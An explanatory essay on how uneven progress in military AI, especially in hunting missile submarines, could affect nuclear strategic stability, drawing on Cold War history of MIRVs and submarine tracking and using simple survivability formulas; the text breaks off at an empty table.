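# How uneven progress in military AI affects strategic stability

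## What strategic stability is and how a military advance can upset it

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by rushing to build new arms. Analysts in the United States developed the idea in the 1950s, as the Americans and the Soviets built up their nuclear arsenals, and governments still invoke it in arguments about weapons and treaties. Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that no nuclear power is tempted to strike first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that none feels pressure to build or change its forces in peacetime.

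Artificial intelligence can affect both, but not every military use of it does. Armed forces use AI for jobs as different as ordering spare parts and searching for submarines, and it improves faster at some jobs than at others. Ordering spare parts more efficiently does not affect a rival's nuclear deterrent, but a country that learned to find all of its rival's missile submarines might be able to destroy that deterrent in one attack.

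### Why fear of an attack can cause one

A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, and the threat is credible only if enough of its weapons would survive the attack. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike is called second-strike capability. Counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities, aim to remove that ability.

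Michael Gerson's chapter in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) recounts the arguments of two books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie argued that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities and that an assured ability to retaliate would prevent war. William Borden expected war anyway, and thought a well-prepared surprise attack on the enemy's atomic forces could decide it. Together, the two arguments imply that deterrence requires retaliatory forces that can survive such an attack, but Washington was slow to see this. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose books gave the theory of strategic stability its standard form, recalls in the book's foreword that a government panel recognised only in 1957 that the American retaliatory force might not survive an attack aimed at it.

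Schelling showed how two governments that both want peace could still end up at war. Suppose each side's missiles can destroy the other's before they are launched. In a crisis, country A does not want to attack, but it can see that B would do far better by firing first than by firing second. B sees the same about A. Each also knows that the other sees this, which gives it more reason to expect an attack, and eventually one may decide that waiting is riskier than attacking. If both sides' forces can survive an attack, firing first gains nothing, so neither side has this reason to expect one.

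James Acton, a nuclear-policy analyst, bases his definitions in Colby and Gerson on that mechanism. He considers a crisis stable when neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. He doubts that a frightened government would usually launch all its weapons. Only Russia has anything close to the forces needed for a large disarming strike against the United States, so a weaker state would more likely fire a few weapons to scare Washington into backing down.

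On this account, arms-race instability comes from the same fear but develops over years instead of minutes. A government can raise the alert of its forces within hours or days, as China did in October 1969 when its defence minister, Lin Biao, feared a Soviet nuclear attack. In August 1978 the United States dispersed aircraft from five bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast. A government can also move weapons it already owns over months, and build more over years. But rivals see these moves too. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and the fear this caused helped persuade him to ship missiles to Cuba. Washington took the missiles as a threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to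 protect itself make its rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind.

A quicker remedy for a government that doubts its missiles would survive is launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before it lands. According to Acton, Soviet planners in the 1960s relied entirely on pre-empting an American attack, and from the early 1970s they developed options for launch on warning and for delayed retaliation. Launch on warning makes a first strike less attractive, because the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos. But a long-range missile crosses between continents in roughly half an hour, and leaders would have only part of that time to decide whether to launch. A convincing false alarm could start a nuclear war by itself.

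How strong these pressures become depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. In nuclear strategy, hiding a submarine protects retaliation and so calms both sides, but a missile shield can help an aggressor, because a shield that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles that a counterforce strike had missed. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control, notes that theorists wanted limits on such defences as well as on counterforce weapons. Soviet officials found this view of defence bizarre, according to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, extended the logic to Soviet forces. Schelling recalls him telling senators that he was pleased to see the Soviets make those forces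 hard to destroy, since they would consider attacking only if they felt open to attack themselves.

Non-nuclear weapons complicate strategic stability. Precise conventional missiles can now threaten some nuclear forces, and nuclear and conventional forces are often located together. The two are entangled when they share bases, sensors or networks, so that an attack on one hits the other. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reports in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that during a brief conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably also have nuclear roles. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Still, a commander under that kind of attack may be unable to tell whether the enemy is targeting ordinary aircraft or nuclear weapons.

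The superpowers had put much of this reasoning in writing by the end of the Cold War. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* of 1990, they agreed to work on removing incentives for a first strike and to favour weapons that could survive one. They also listed events that might bring on a nuclear war, including accident, miscalculation, terrorism and "unexpected technological breakthrough".

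Some people doubt that the idea of strategic stability explains much. Governments use the term loosely, sometimes for any absence of war between nuclear powers and sometimes for friendly relations in general. Many Chinese scholars doubt that it fits a relationship as unequal as China's with the United States. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* disputes the history behind the idea. Pearl Harbor, the model for an attack without warning, followed American demands that both governments knew made war likely. Most historians now attribute the First World War to deliberate political decisions and give much less weight to runaway mobilisation timetables.

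Acton concedes that politics drives conflict. He claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, no government should feel pressured to fire because the other might fire first. The historical criticism weakens this claim less, since most of the cases predate 1945, when no state could hope to disarm a great power in an hour.

Governments do not always want stability. The United States promised to defend Western Europe against larger conventional forces, and the promise was more believable if it might use nuclear weapons first. Some American strategists still argue that adversaries should fear a disarming strike because fear makes them cautious. A state that thinks this way may see better detection of hidden missiles as a benefit and pursue it knowing that it will alarm the other side.

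### Military AI and the phrase "arms race"

Military AI is software that does work for armed forces that used to need human perception or judgement. It picks out vehicles in satellite images and engine noise in sonar recordings, steers drones, proposes targets, looks for flaws in computer networks, predicts which aircraft parts will fail next, and helps design new weapons. Since the mid-2010s many analysts have described the competition to acquire it, above all between the United States and China, as an arms race. Others think the term is misleading, because an arms race is usually a contest over things both sides can count, such as battleships or missiles, in which each side builds because the other does. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a battleship, and companies develop much of it for civilian customers. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University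 of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that militaries gain more often from fitting a new technology into training, doctrine and routine than from inventing it. If so, the country with the best AI models does not necessarily have the best-armed military.

The phrase "arms race" also suggests that racing ends in war, a claim on which scholars disagree. The fiercest arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, led to no war between them. There is still a case for using the term, because governments watch each other's AI programmes and cite them as a reason to hurry. Arms-race stability concerns this kind of haste, driven by fear of falling behind.

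For nuclear questions, uneven progress in AI matters more than which country leads in AI overall. Progress is uneven when AI improves faster in some military uses than in others, including the uses that would offset them. If software for finding submarines improves by the same amount as software that helps them hide, little may change, but a five-year lead for the finding software might change a great deal. Perry World House expects armed forces to adopt AI slowly enough that its military uses will keep changing for years. Slow adoption seems more likely for fleets, which need new sensors and new crews, than for programs that break into other programs.

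### Nuclear relations in 2026

New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, leaving the world's two largest arsenals without treaty limits. President Donald Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to its central limits while the two governments worked on a replacement, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new approach that would include China.

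Talks between the United States, Russia and China on reducing nuclear risks have hardly begun. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable. China and the United States had last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing chose not to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. Washington broke off its stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

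Governments may have discussed AI while preparing for the summit. Eight days before it, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) cited a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Neither Reuters nor the Arms Control Association mentions such a commitment in its account of the declaration. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were a good thing.

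SIPRI estimated that there were 12,187 nuclear warheads worldwide in January 2026. Of these, 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. SIPRI expects both countries to deploy more. China has around 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country, but even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has in its stockpile today. The three countries are not yet the nuclear "peers" they are sometimes called, though they may become so. The gap matters for AI because an attacker has fewer weapons to destroy in a smaller force, so a first strike against it can look feasible sooner.

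American policy sends China mixed signals. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon was planning new guidance that would put less weight on "damage limitation", the mission of defeating an enemy's nuclear forces by destroying them on the ground, intercepting them in flight or disabling them by other means. Elbridge Colby, the official in charge of defence policy and a co-editor of the 2013 volume on strategic stability, said that with both countries nuclear-armed, neither the United States nor China could absolutely dominate. Yet the same administration is planning Golden Dome, a missile-defence system estimated to cost $1.2 trillion, so a Chinese planner would be unwise to look only at the guidance.

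### Counting the warheads that would arrive

A short formula gives a rough measure of how much retaliation a first strike would leave:

**warheads arriving = W × (1 − p) × (1 − q)**

W is the number of warheads in the hidden force, and p is the chance that the attacker finds and destroys any given carrier, such as a submarine or a missile truck, before it fires. Disabling a carrier counts the same as destroying it. The chance that defences intercept any given warhead launched by a surviving carrier is q. The result is an average, so the outcome of a real war could be well above or below it.

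A hypothetical navy has five submarines at sea, each carrying 80 warheads, so W is 400. If the attacker has a 0.1 chance of sinking each submarine (p) and a 0.1 chance of stopping each warhead, an average of 400 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 324 warheads arrive, and a first strike would be suicidal. If better detection raises p to 0.9 while defences stay the same, the average falls to 36. If the chance of interception also rises to 0.9, it falls to 4.

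How many nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack is a political judgement. On the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that a country needs only about ten. By that standard 36 would be ample and 4 too few, although few leaders would willingly accept the catastrophe of 4 nuclear explosions over cities. The example also shows the risk of judging advances one at a time. Better detection and better interception each cut retaliation by a factor of nine, and together they cut it by a factor of 81.

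An attacker would care a great deal about the chance of destroying every submarine, which an average does not show. Suppose p is 0.9 and the five searches are independent, so that finding one submarine does not help to find the others. The chance of destroying all five is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59. In the other 41 per cent of cases at least one submarine survives, and a single survivor can deliver about 72 warheads through the weak defences of the earlier example. Now suppose that one method exposes either all the submarines or none, as might happen if a new way of processing sensor data picked up a trace that every boat of that class leaves. The chance of destroying all five is then 0.9. The average number of warheads arriving is 36 in both cases, but the second attacker is much closer to a disarming strike. To do as well with independent searches, the attacker would need a p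 of about 0.98 for each submarine.

This is a reason to worry more about AI than the average alone would justify, since the same software can run against every target at once. But a flaw in the training data or a cheap decoy can also make that software fail against every target at once, and an attacker who trusted it would then face all five submarines and about 360 warheads.

The defender can respond by building more submarines. To restore 324 arriving warheads after p has risen from 0.1 to 0.9, the hypothetical navy would need 3,600 warheads at sea on 45 submarines, not far short of all the warheads that SIPRI counted as deployed worldwide. Few countries could afford that, and a sensible navy would spend the money on quieter submarines or decoys instead. Which side gives up first depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's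 spending. Either way, the defender has a strong reason to change its forces in peacetime, which weakens arms-race stability before any crisis begins.

Cold War analysts built far more elaborate models of this type, but Acton fairly warns that they favoured silo hardness and missile accuracy because these were easy to quantify, and left out panic, bad advice and misread signals. The formula here leaves them out too. The defender also doesn't know the true value of p. A government that believes its submarines have become visible may put its other missiles on launch on warning even if the belief is wrong, so an exaggerated claim about AI could cause some of the same damage as a real breakthrough.

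Gains in logistics or maintenance can affect the formula only indirectly. Software that predicts engine failures or routes fuel convoys does not itself change the chance of finding a submarine or stopping a warhead. But better maintenance might keep more of the attacker's search aircraft flying, which would raise p a little, or might let the defender keep a sixth submarine at sea, which would add 80 warheads to W. These gains can also help a country win a conventional war and so make a nuclear-armed loser desperate. Such effects are slower and easier to see coming than a sudden loss of concealment. AI that speeds up weapons research, by contrast, could move p and q together, and some theorists argue that fast shifts in power invite preventive war.

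The formula also leaves out time. A country with plenty of survivable weapons can still be in danger if its leaders believe they have four minutes to decide, or if an attack on their communications leaves them unsure whether an order would get through. So three questions about any military use of AI bear on strategic stability: whether it threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, whether it shortens the time leaders have to decide, and whether the other side can offset it as fast as it arrives.

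## Multiple-warhead missiles and missile defences in the Cold War

Between the late 1960s and the early 1980s, American and Soviet engineers improved their long-range missiles much faster than anyone could strengthen missile silos. In 1972 the two governments limited missile defences but did not restrict the most dangerous of the new offensive technologies. Historians have good records of the episode, which makes it a useful precedent for judging how uneven progress in AI might upset a nuclear balance.

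Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, date the stalemate between the superpowers to the mid-1960s, when neither could hope to disarm the other because there were too many targets and missile guidance was poor. Guidance then improved, and engineers developed MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States fitted MIRVs to land-based missiles in 1970 and to submarine missiles in 1971, and the Soviet Union deployed its first on land in 1974. The American land-based missile of that generation, the Minuteman III, is still in service. The Air Force test-fired one on 17 November 2026, two days before the Shenzhen summit, according to Cook (2026), in *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*.

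### Accuracy against concrete

A silo can survive a nuclear explosion unless the explosion is very close. The lethal radius (LR) is how close a warhead must land to destroy the silo, and the circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives the standard formula for a single warhead:

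**chance of a kill = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)^2)**

If a warhead's lethal radius equals its circular error probable (CEP), its chance of destroying the target is 0.5. Halving the CEP raises that chance to 0.94. Doubling the yield raises it only to 0.67, because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield. An attacker would need eight times the yield to reach 0.94 without improving accuracy.

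According to a 1983 article in Scientific American, analysts generally estimated that Minuteman silos could withstand a pressure of up to 2,000 pounds per square inch, which a half-megaton Soviet warhead would produce out to about 300 metres. Such a warhead would have a 16 per cent chance of destroying a silo if its CEP were 600 metres, and a 94 per cent chance if its CEP were 150 metres. The defender could harden the silo, but the lethal radius shrinks only with roughly the cube root of hardness, so offsetting a halving of the CEP would take a silo about eight times as hard. Accuracy matters little in an attack on a city, so a government that sees its rival's missiles becoming more accurate has good reason to suspect a counterforce purpose.

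These numbers were less certain than they look. The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly in all directions, but people often apply it to weapons that miss by much more along the line of flight than across it. An essay in The New York Review of Books questioned the common assumption that a missile fired 6,000 miles could land within 600 feet of a target at most fifty yards wide. A former member of the Carter administration told the essay's author that accepting this assumption was the administration's greatest single mistake in defence policy. The essay blamed the assumption for the decision to build the MX, a large new American missile.

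### Why extra warheads were worse than extra missiles

Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, in silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 80 and has none left, while the victim has 20. If both countries double their forces to 200 missiles, the attacker still ends with none and the victim has 40. Building more single-warhead missiles adds targets as fast as it adds weapons, so strategists worried less about growth in missile numbers.

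MIRVs add warheads without adding targets. With three warheads on each missile, the attacker can aim two at each of the 100 silos, which takes 200 warheads, or 67 missiles, and leaves 33 missiles in reserve. A silo has a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of surviving both warheads, so the victim keeps about 4 missiles. Both governments know before the crisis begins that whichever country fires first will have 33 missiles left against the other's 4.

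In a real attack, the explosion of one warhead can destroy or deflect the next one headed for the same silo, an effect called fratricide. If fratricide ruled out a second shot, 20 silos would survive, but the attacker would have fired only 34 missiles and would still have 66. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik, 2017) reports that Lieber and Press argue that accuracy has since removed this problem, because warheads that explode near a silo now destroy it, and one that fails in flight does not get in the way of its replacement. A better option for the victim is to launch on warning, despite the danger of false alarms.

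Even a successful attack of this kind would leave the victim with 12 warheads in silos, besides whatever it had on submarines and bombers. Leitenberg (2026), in an analysis from the Soviet era, judged that both superpowers had long been able to destroy the other's economy even after plausible losses. Hawks replied that the attacker could use its reserve to threaten the victim's cities and deter retaliation. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that by tolerating the Soviet advantage in heavy missiles, Washington would concede the possibility of a military and political victory. The attacker's threat is logical, but it relies on a government that has just suffered hundreds of nuclear explosions to reason calmly about the prospect of hundreds more.

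### How the 1972 agreements steered the race

The Pentagon publicly justified MIRVs as a response to missile defence. A hundred interceptors might in principle stop 100 single-warhead missiles, but not the 300 warheads that the same missiles would carry with MIRVs. Krepon recounts in *Why MIRV?* that the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told Congress in 1969 that MIRVs were a hedge, which could become a subject for negotiation if Moscow turned out not to be protecting its cities. The danger was publicly known, since a House Subcommittee on National Security Policy and Scientific Developments devoted part of a report from the same Congress to MIRV as a "first strike" weapon.

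The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) came close to meeting Foster's condition. The superpowers signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, according to NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation. Two hundred interceptors could not defend a continent, so MIRVs had lost most of their purpose as a hedge against missile defences. *MIRV* (1976), a technical history of the American programme, asked why the Soviets were paying for MIRVs when no extensive defences threatened their missiles.

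The other document, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of land-based and submarine missiles for five years. It did not address MIRVs, according to the Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*. Neither government could build a national shield or add missiles, but both could keep adding warheads. Schelling recognised that the freeze made matters worse, because it capped the number of targets while the number of warheads aimed at them grew.

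Washington could probably have monitored a ban on MIRV flight tests without inspectors on Soviet soil, but it was ahead and wanted to stay ahead. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls the result the "MIRV-Mistake". The political scientist Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* that American leaders deliberately used arms control to steer the race away from numbers, where Congress constrained them, and towards technology, where they had the advantage. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, cite a remark from Green's archival research in which the defence secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made verification harder.

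The American monopoly on MIRVs lasted about four years. Pentagon officials had feared that Soviet improvements would one day make the Minuteman missiles "sitting ducks", in the words of the Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*. In 1976 a panel known as Team B reviewed the intelligence on Soviet strategy and reached alarming conclusions, which influenced official estimates that Moscow aimed to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war", according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Soviet commanders had a similar fear of the Americans. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that, according to former Soviet officials, the high command had seen American missile fields as first-strike weapons. The officials also described a 1968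 Soviet study that found Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

The American alarm rested partly on a mistake. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, Washington did not know that Soviet engineers were struggling to make their MIRVs accurate enough to destroy silos. By American estimates, land-based missiles carried 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads in 1980 but only 24 per cent of American ones, so better accuracy endangered the Soviet Union far more. Congress nevertheless spent years considering the vulnerability of Minuteman. The Congressional Research Service (1981) discussed nine proposals, which included recognising that the missiles were not vulnerable, launching on warning, defending the MX with interceptors and moving it among shelters to conceal its location.

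Later negotiators found MIRVs much harder to remove than they would have been to stop in 1972. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number of missiles that could carry them, but critics said it left the Soviet heavy missiles too strong, and the Senate never approved it. START I, signed in 1991, cut warheads as well as missiles. *Negotiating Primacy* argues that it still favoured the United States, because it prioritised cutting the Soviet weapons that most worried Washington and left accurate American ones relatively unrestricted. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The US withdrawal, recorded in the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, also freed Washington to plan national defences such as Golden Dome.

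In 2010, the United States unilaterally decided to put a single warhead on each of its 450 Minuteman IIIs, to reduce the incentive for either side to strike first, according to *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. It had first deployed the missiles with MIRVs four decades earlier.

### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

MIRVs threatened missiles at known locations. Most strategists thought missiles on submarines, trucks or trains were safe, because no attacker could find enough of them. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, Long and Green (2015) use declassified histories and officials' recollections to argue that American intelligence was much better at finding them than most experts believed.

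Their best evidence concerns submarines. In the deep ocean, temperature and pressure bend sound into a layer where it can travel for hundreds of miles, and the US Navy used this to listen for submarines with a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS. Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the boats carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. SOSUS gave a boat's rough position, and a quiet American submarine then found and followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the boats they were trailing.

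Later in the 1970s the Soviet navy introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from guarded waters near home. Those waters were too shallow for long-range listening, so the Americans responded with ships that towed very long sonar arrays and with temporary listening networks. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled being confident that he could attack the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how American strategy by then included a plan to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis by targeting these submarines.

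Long and Green's case is weaker for mobile missiles. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its truck-mounted SS-25, the White House ordered urgent work on ways to attack such weapons. Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and their radio messages could help the Americans to locate it. But the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, still keeps its account of the results secret, and a stealth drone designed to follow the launchers never entered service. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expects sceptics to object to how often Long and Green write "suggestive", "likely" and "could have". The official goal of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile force was also modest for a first strike, because it might have left up to half of the force intact.

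Sceptics also point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers produced no confirmed kills. Long and Green reply that the Americans had barely studied the Scud force beforehand. Iraqi commanders also sent their orders by landline and courier, which would be a slow and fragile way to control nuclear weapons.

Meanwhile, silos became easier to destroy. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. In the kill formula, with the yield unchanged, the CEP would have to shrink to about a fifth of its old size to produce the same increase.

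### Why deterrence held

Long and Green infer that secure retaliatory forces are harder to build than most experts think, and that today's smaller arsenals may be more exposed than the Soviet one was. They do not claim that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union. An attacker must destroy the weapons it finds, and during the 1960s the Soviets hardened their silos and learned to launch within minutes in a crisis. A government that sees its rival invest in tracking its weapons may conclude that the rival believes in first strikes, which weakens crisis stability.

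Lieber and Press draw a more hawkish lesson. They argue that further arms reductions could make a first strike easier by leaving fewer targets for increasingly accurate weapons. They want the United States to keep improving its counterforce weapons, partly to discourage an enemy that is losing a conventional war from using nuclear weapons. They admit that these improvements may cause arms races.

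Defenders of the "nuclear revolution", the theory that further competition is pointless once both sides can retaliate, disagree with Green. In the roundtable on Green's book, Charles Glaser argues that the Cold War balance was sturdier than Green claims, and questions whether any nuclear advantage matters much when both forces are large. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw man. But the theory does not easily explain why leaders who were supposedly secure continued the arms race. A former student of Glaser's, writing in War on the Rocks, finds Green's explanation very compelling. Fiona Cunningham, however, objects in the roundtable that Green never reconciles the intense peacetime competition with the absence of war between the superpowers.

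Both views are compatible with the fact that deterrence held. Soviet retaliation may have been certain enough to deter an attack whatever the US Navy could find, or American leaders may have doubted that the tracking would work in an actual attack. Looking at a wider set of cases, Ludvik finds that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals, but none of the crises he cites ended in one. He attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, and leaves open whether these restraints will hold as detection improves.

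The evidence that detection drives arms races is stronger. The Soviet Union had a spy ring inside the US Navy, and Soviet behaviour suggests that the country took the threat to its submarines seriously. It kept its newer submarines in guarded waters, and the United States paid for new ships and sensors to hunt them there. Each move took years, so the other side had time to respond.

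## Finding ballistic-missile submarines

Ballistic-missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to destroy because seawater blocks light and radio waves within a short distance and the ocean is very large. Satellites can photograph missile silos, trucks and submarines in port, but they lose a submarine once it dives. According to the Naval Submarine League, an association of American submariners, submarines will soon carry nearly 70 per cent of the United States' strategic nuclear deterrent.

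The US Navy could follow many Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War because they were noisy. Modern missile submarines are much quieter, and some analysts expect AI to make them findable again.

### Searching, tracking and striking

To disarm a submarine force, an attacker would have to find and track every boat at sea, then sink them all at nearly the same moment, since any surviving crew could fire. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, estimates how long the search might take under assumptions that favour the attacker. In the scenario, five Russian or Chinese missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometres of sea. The United States already knows which fifth of the area each boat is in and sends ten attack submarines, two to each fifth. An attack submarine detects any submarine within 10 kilometres and never raises a false alarm. It moves at 10 kilometres an hour,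 so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour.

If the missile submarines stayed still, the hunters would find all five within 63 days. But submarines move, and may wander into water that a hunter has already searched. The chance of having found a given boat after t days is then roughly:

**chance of detection = 1 − e^(−t/63)**

After 60 days, the chance of having found any given boat is about 60%, and the chance of having found all five is roughly 10%. After 180 days, those chances rise to about 95% and 75%. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, because some hunters would have to keep tracking the boats found in the first week while others spent months looking for the rest. Running one such search against Russia and another against China would take 20 attack submarines, two-fifths of the 50 that the US Navy had in 2022.

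Tracking a submarine after finding it is also hard. An hour after a hunter loses contact with a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour, the submarine could be anywhere in an area of about 250 square kilometres. After a day, that area grows to nearly 150,000 square kilometres. Tracking software is designed to link scattered detections into the path of one submarine, but false alarms can also form a plausible path. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

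An attacker could skip the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine from the start of its patrol. Stefanick considers this the most plausible plan, but the defender knows to look for the attacker's vessels near the port.

### Sonar

A submarine's machinery and propeller make noise, and sound travels much farther through water than light does. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to detect that noise without revealing the listener. Its range depends on how loud the submarine is, how noisy the surrounding sea is and how the water bends the sound. Chinese researchers modelled this range for the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands that leads from the East China Sea to the Pacific. According to the figures Stefanick reproduces, an American ship towing a sonar array would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres, and a long array on the seabed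 would detect it at 5 to 63 kilometres. A fast submarine might be audible at 90 kilometres, which gives crews on patrol a good reason to go slowly.

The sea causes much of this variation. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water will shorten sonar's range in most of the areas it examined.

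AI can help passive sonar detect faint sounds and identify what made them. Suppose software checks each of 10,000 sensors for signs of a submarine once a minute. At 14.4 million checks a day, even one false alarm per million checks would produce about 14 a day, more than the number of missile submarines most countries own. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but would also miss quiet submarines. A neural network trained to distinguish submarines from trawlers and whales might catch fainter sounds without raising more false alarms.

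In open water the intensity of sound falls with the square of the distance, so software that could recognise a sound a quarter as strong would double the detection range. A submarine that radiated a quarter as much sound would cancel the gain. Stefanick finds that published neural-network detectors still perform worse when a signal is weak compared with the background, as a missile submarine's usually is. Training data is also a problem, because a navy can record its own submarines at any time but must get close to a rival's newest ones to record them.

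Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. The sound weakens on the way out and again on the way back, and rubber-like coatings on the hull absorb part of it. In the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar has a range of about 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the depth of the sonar. The pulse can also be heard from much farther away than the sonar can detect a submarine, so it warns the submarine and exposes the hunter. Navies can partly avoid this by separating the transmitter from a set of silent receivers. AI could help to combine the receivers' data and to tell a hull from a rock. This arrangement is most useful to a country guarding its own waters, which does not need to hide the transmitter.

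### Magnetic sensors, radar and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which a sensitive instrument can detect from about 1 kilometre away. Quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields through their effects on atoms or other very small systems, might do better, and some people claim a range of 6 kilometres. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor at 6 kilometres would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker than at 1 kilometre. AI could help subtract natural magnetic variation, but a more sensitive instrument also responds to more false targets, including decoys.

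Surveys of quantum technology disagree about how much this matters. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that quantum sensors could cancel the advantage that stealth has given submarines for decades. *Quantum Technology for Military Applications* (2021) notes that sonar reaches farther, and cites a judgement that quantum technology will have little effect on missile submarines. The sceptics seem to be right for now, since even the disputed range of 6 kilometres is short in an ocean.

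Radar waves hardly penetrate seawater, so radar satellites are used to look for a submarine's effects on the surface. A moving submarine leaves a turbulent wake, which may rise and alter the pattern of small waves some distance behind the hull. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into one detailed image, can observe the surface at night and through cloud. The superpowers have studied the idea since the 1970s. In recent Chinese simulations, the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, and when the radar's distance was large relative to the radar's speed. AI might pick out a submarine's faint wake among those of surface ships, but only if the wake reaches the surface.

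Lidar, which measures reflections from laser pulses, can detect objects a little way below the water's surface. Stefanick estimates that a satellite travelling at 7 kilometres a second would need to fire about 2,000 powerful pulses a second for three to hit a hull 10 metres wide. The laser would need about 2 kilowatts, a fifth of the minimum power of a laser weapon. Clouds, which cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, would interrupt tracking. Better software could sort the reflections, but it could not recover light that the water had absorbed.

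### How many sensors a search needs

A simple calculation shows why detection range matters so much. If identical sensors sit in a honeycomb pattern, with just enough overlap to leave no gaps, then:

**sensors needed = 0.385 × area ÷ range²**

The smaller area in the table is about the size of the Russian or Chinese patrol waters in Stefanick's example. The larger area is ten times as big, which is closer in size to the waters open to American missile submarines.

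| Detection range | Sensors for 3 million km² | Sensors for 30 million km² |
|---|---|---|
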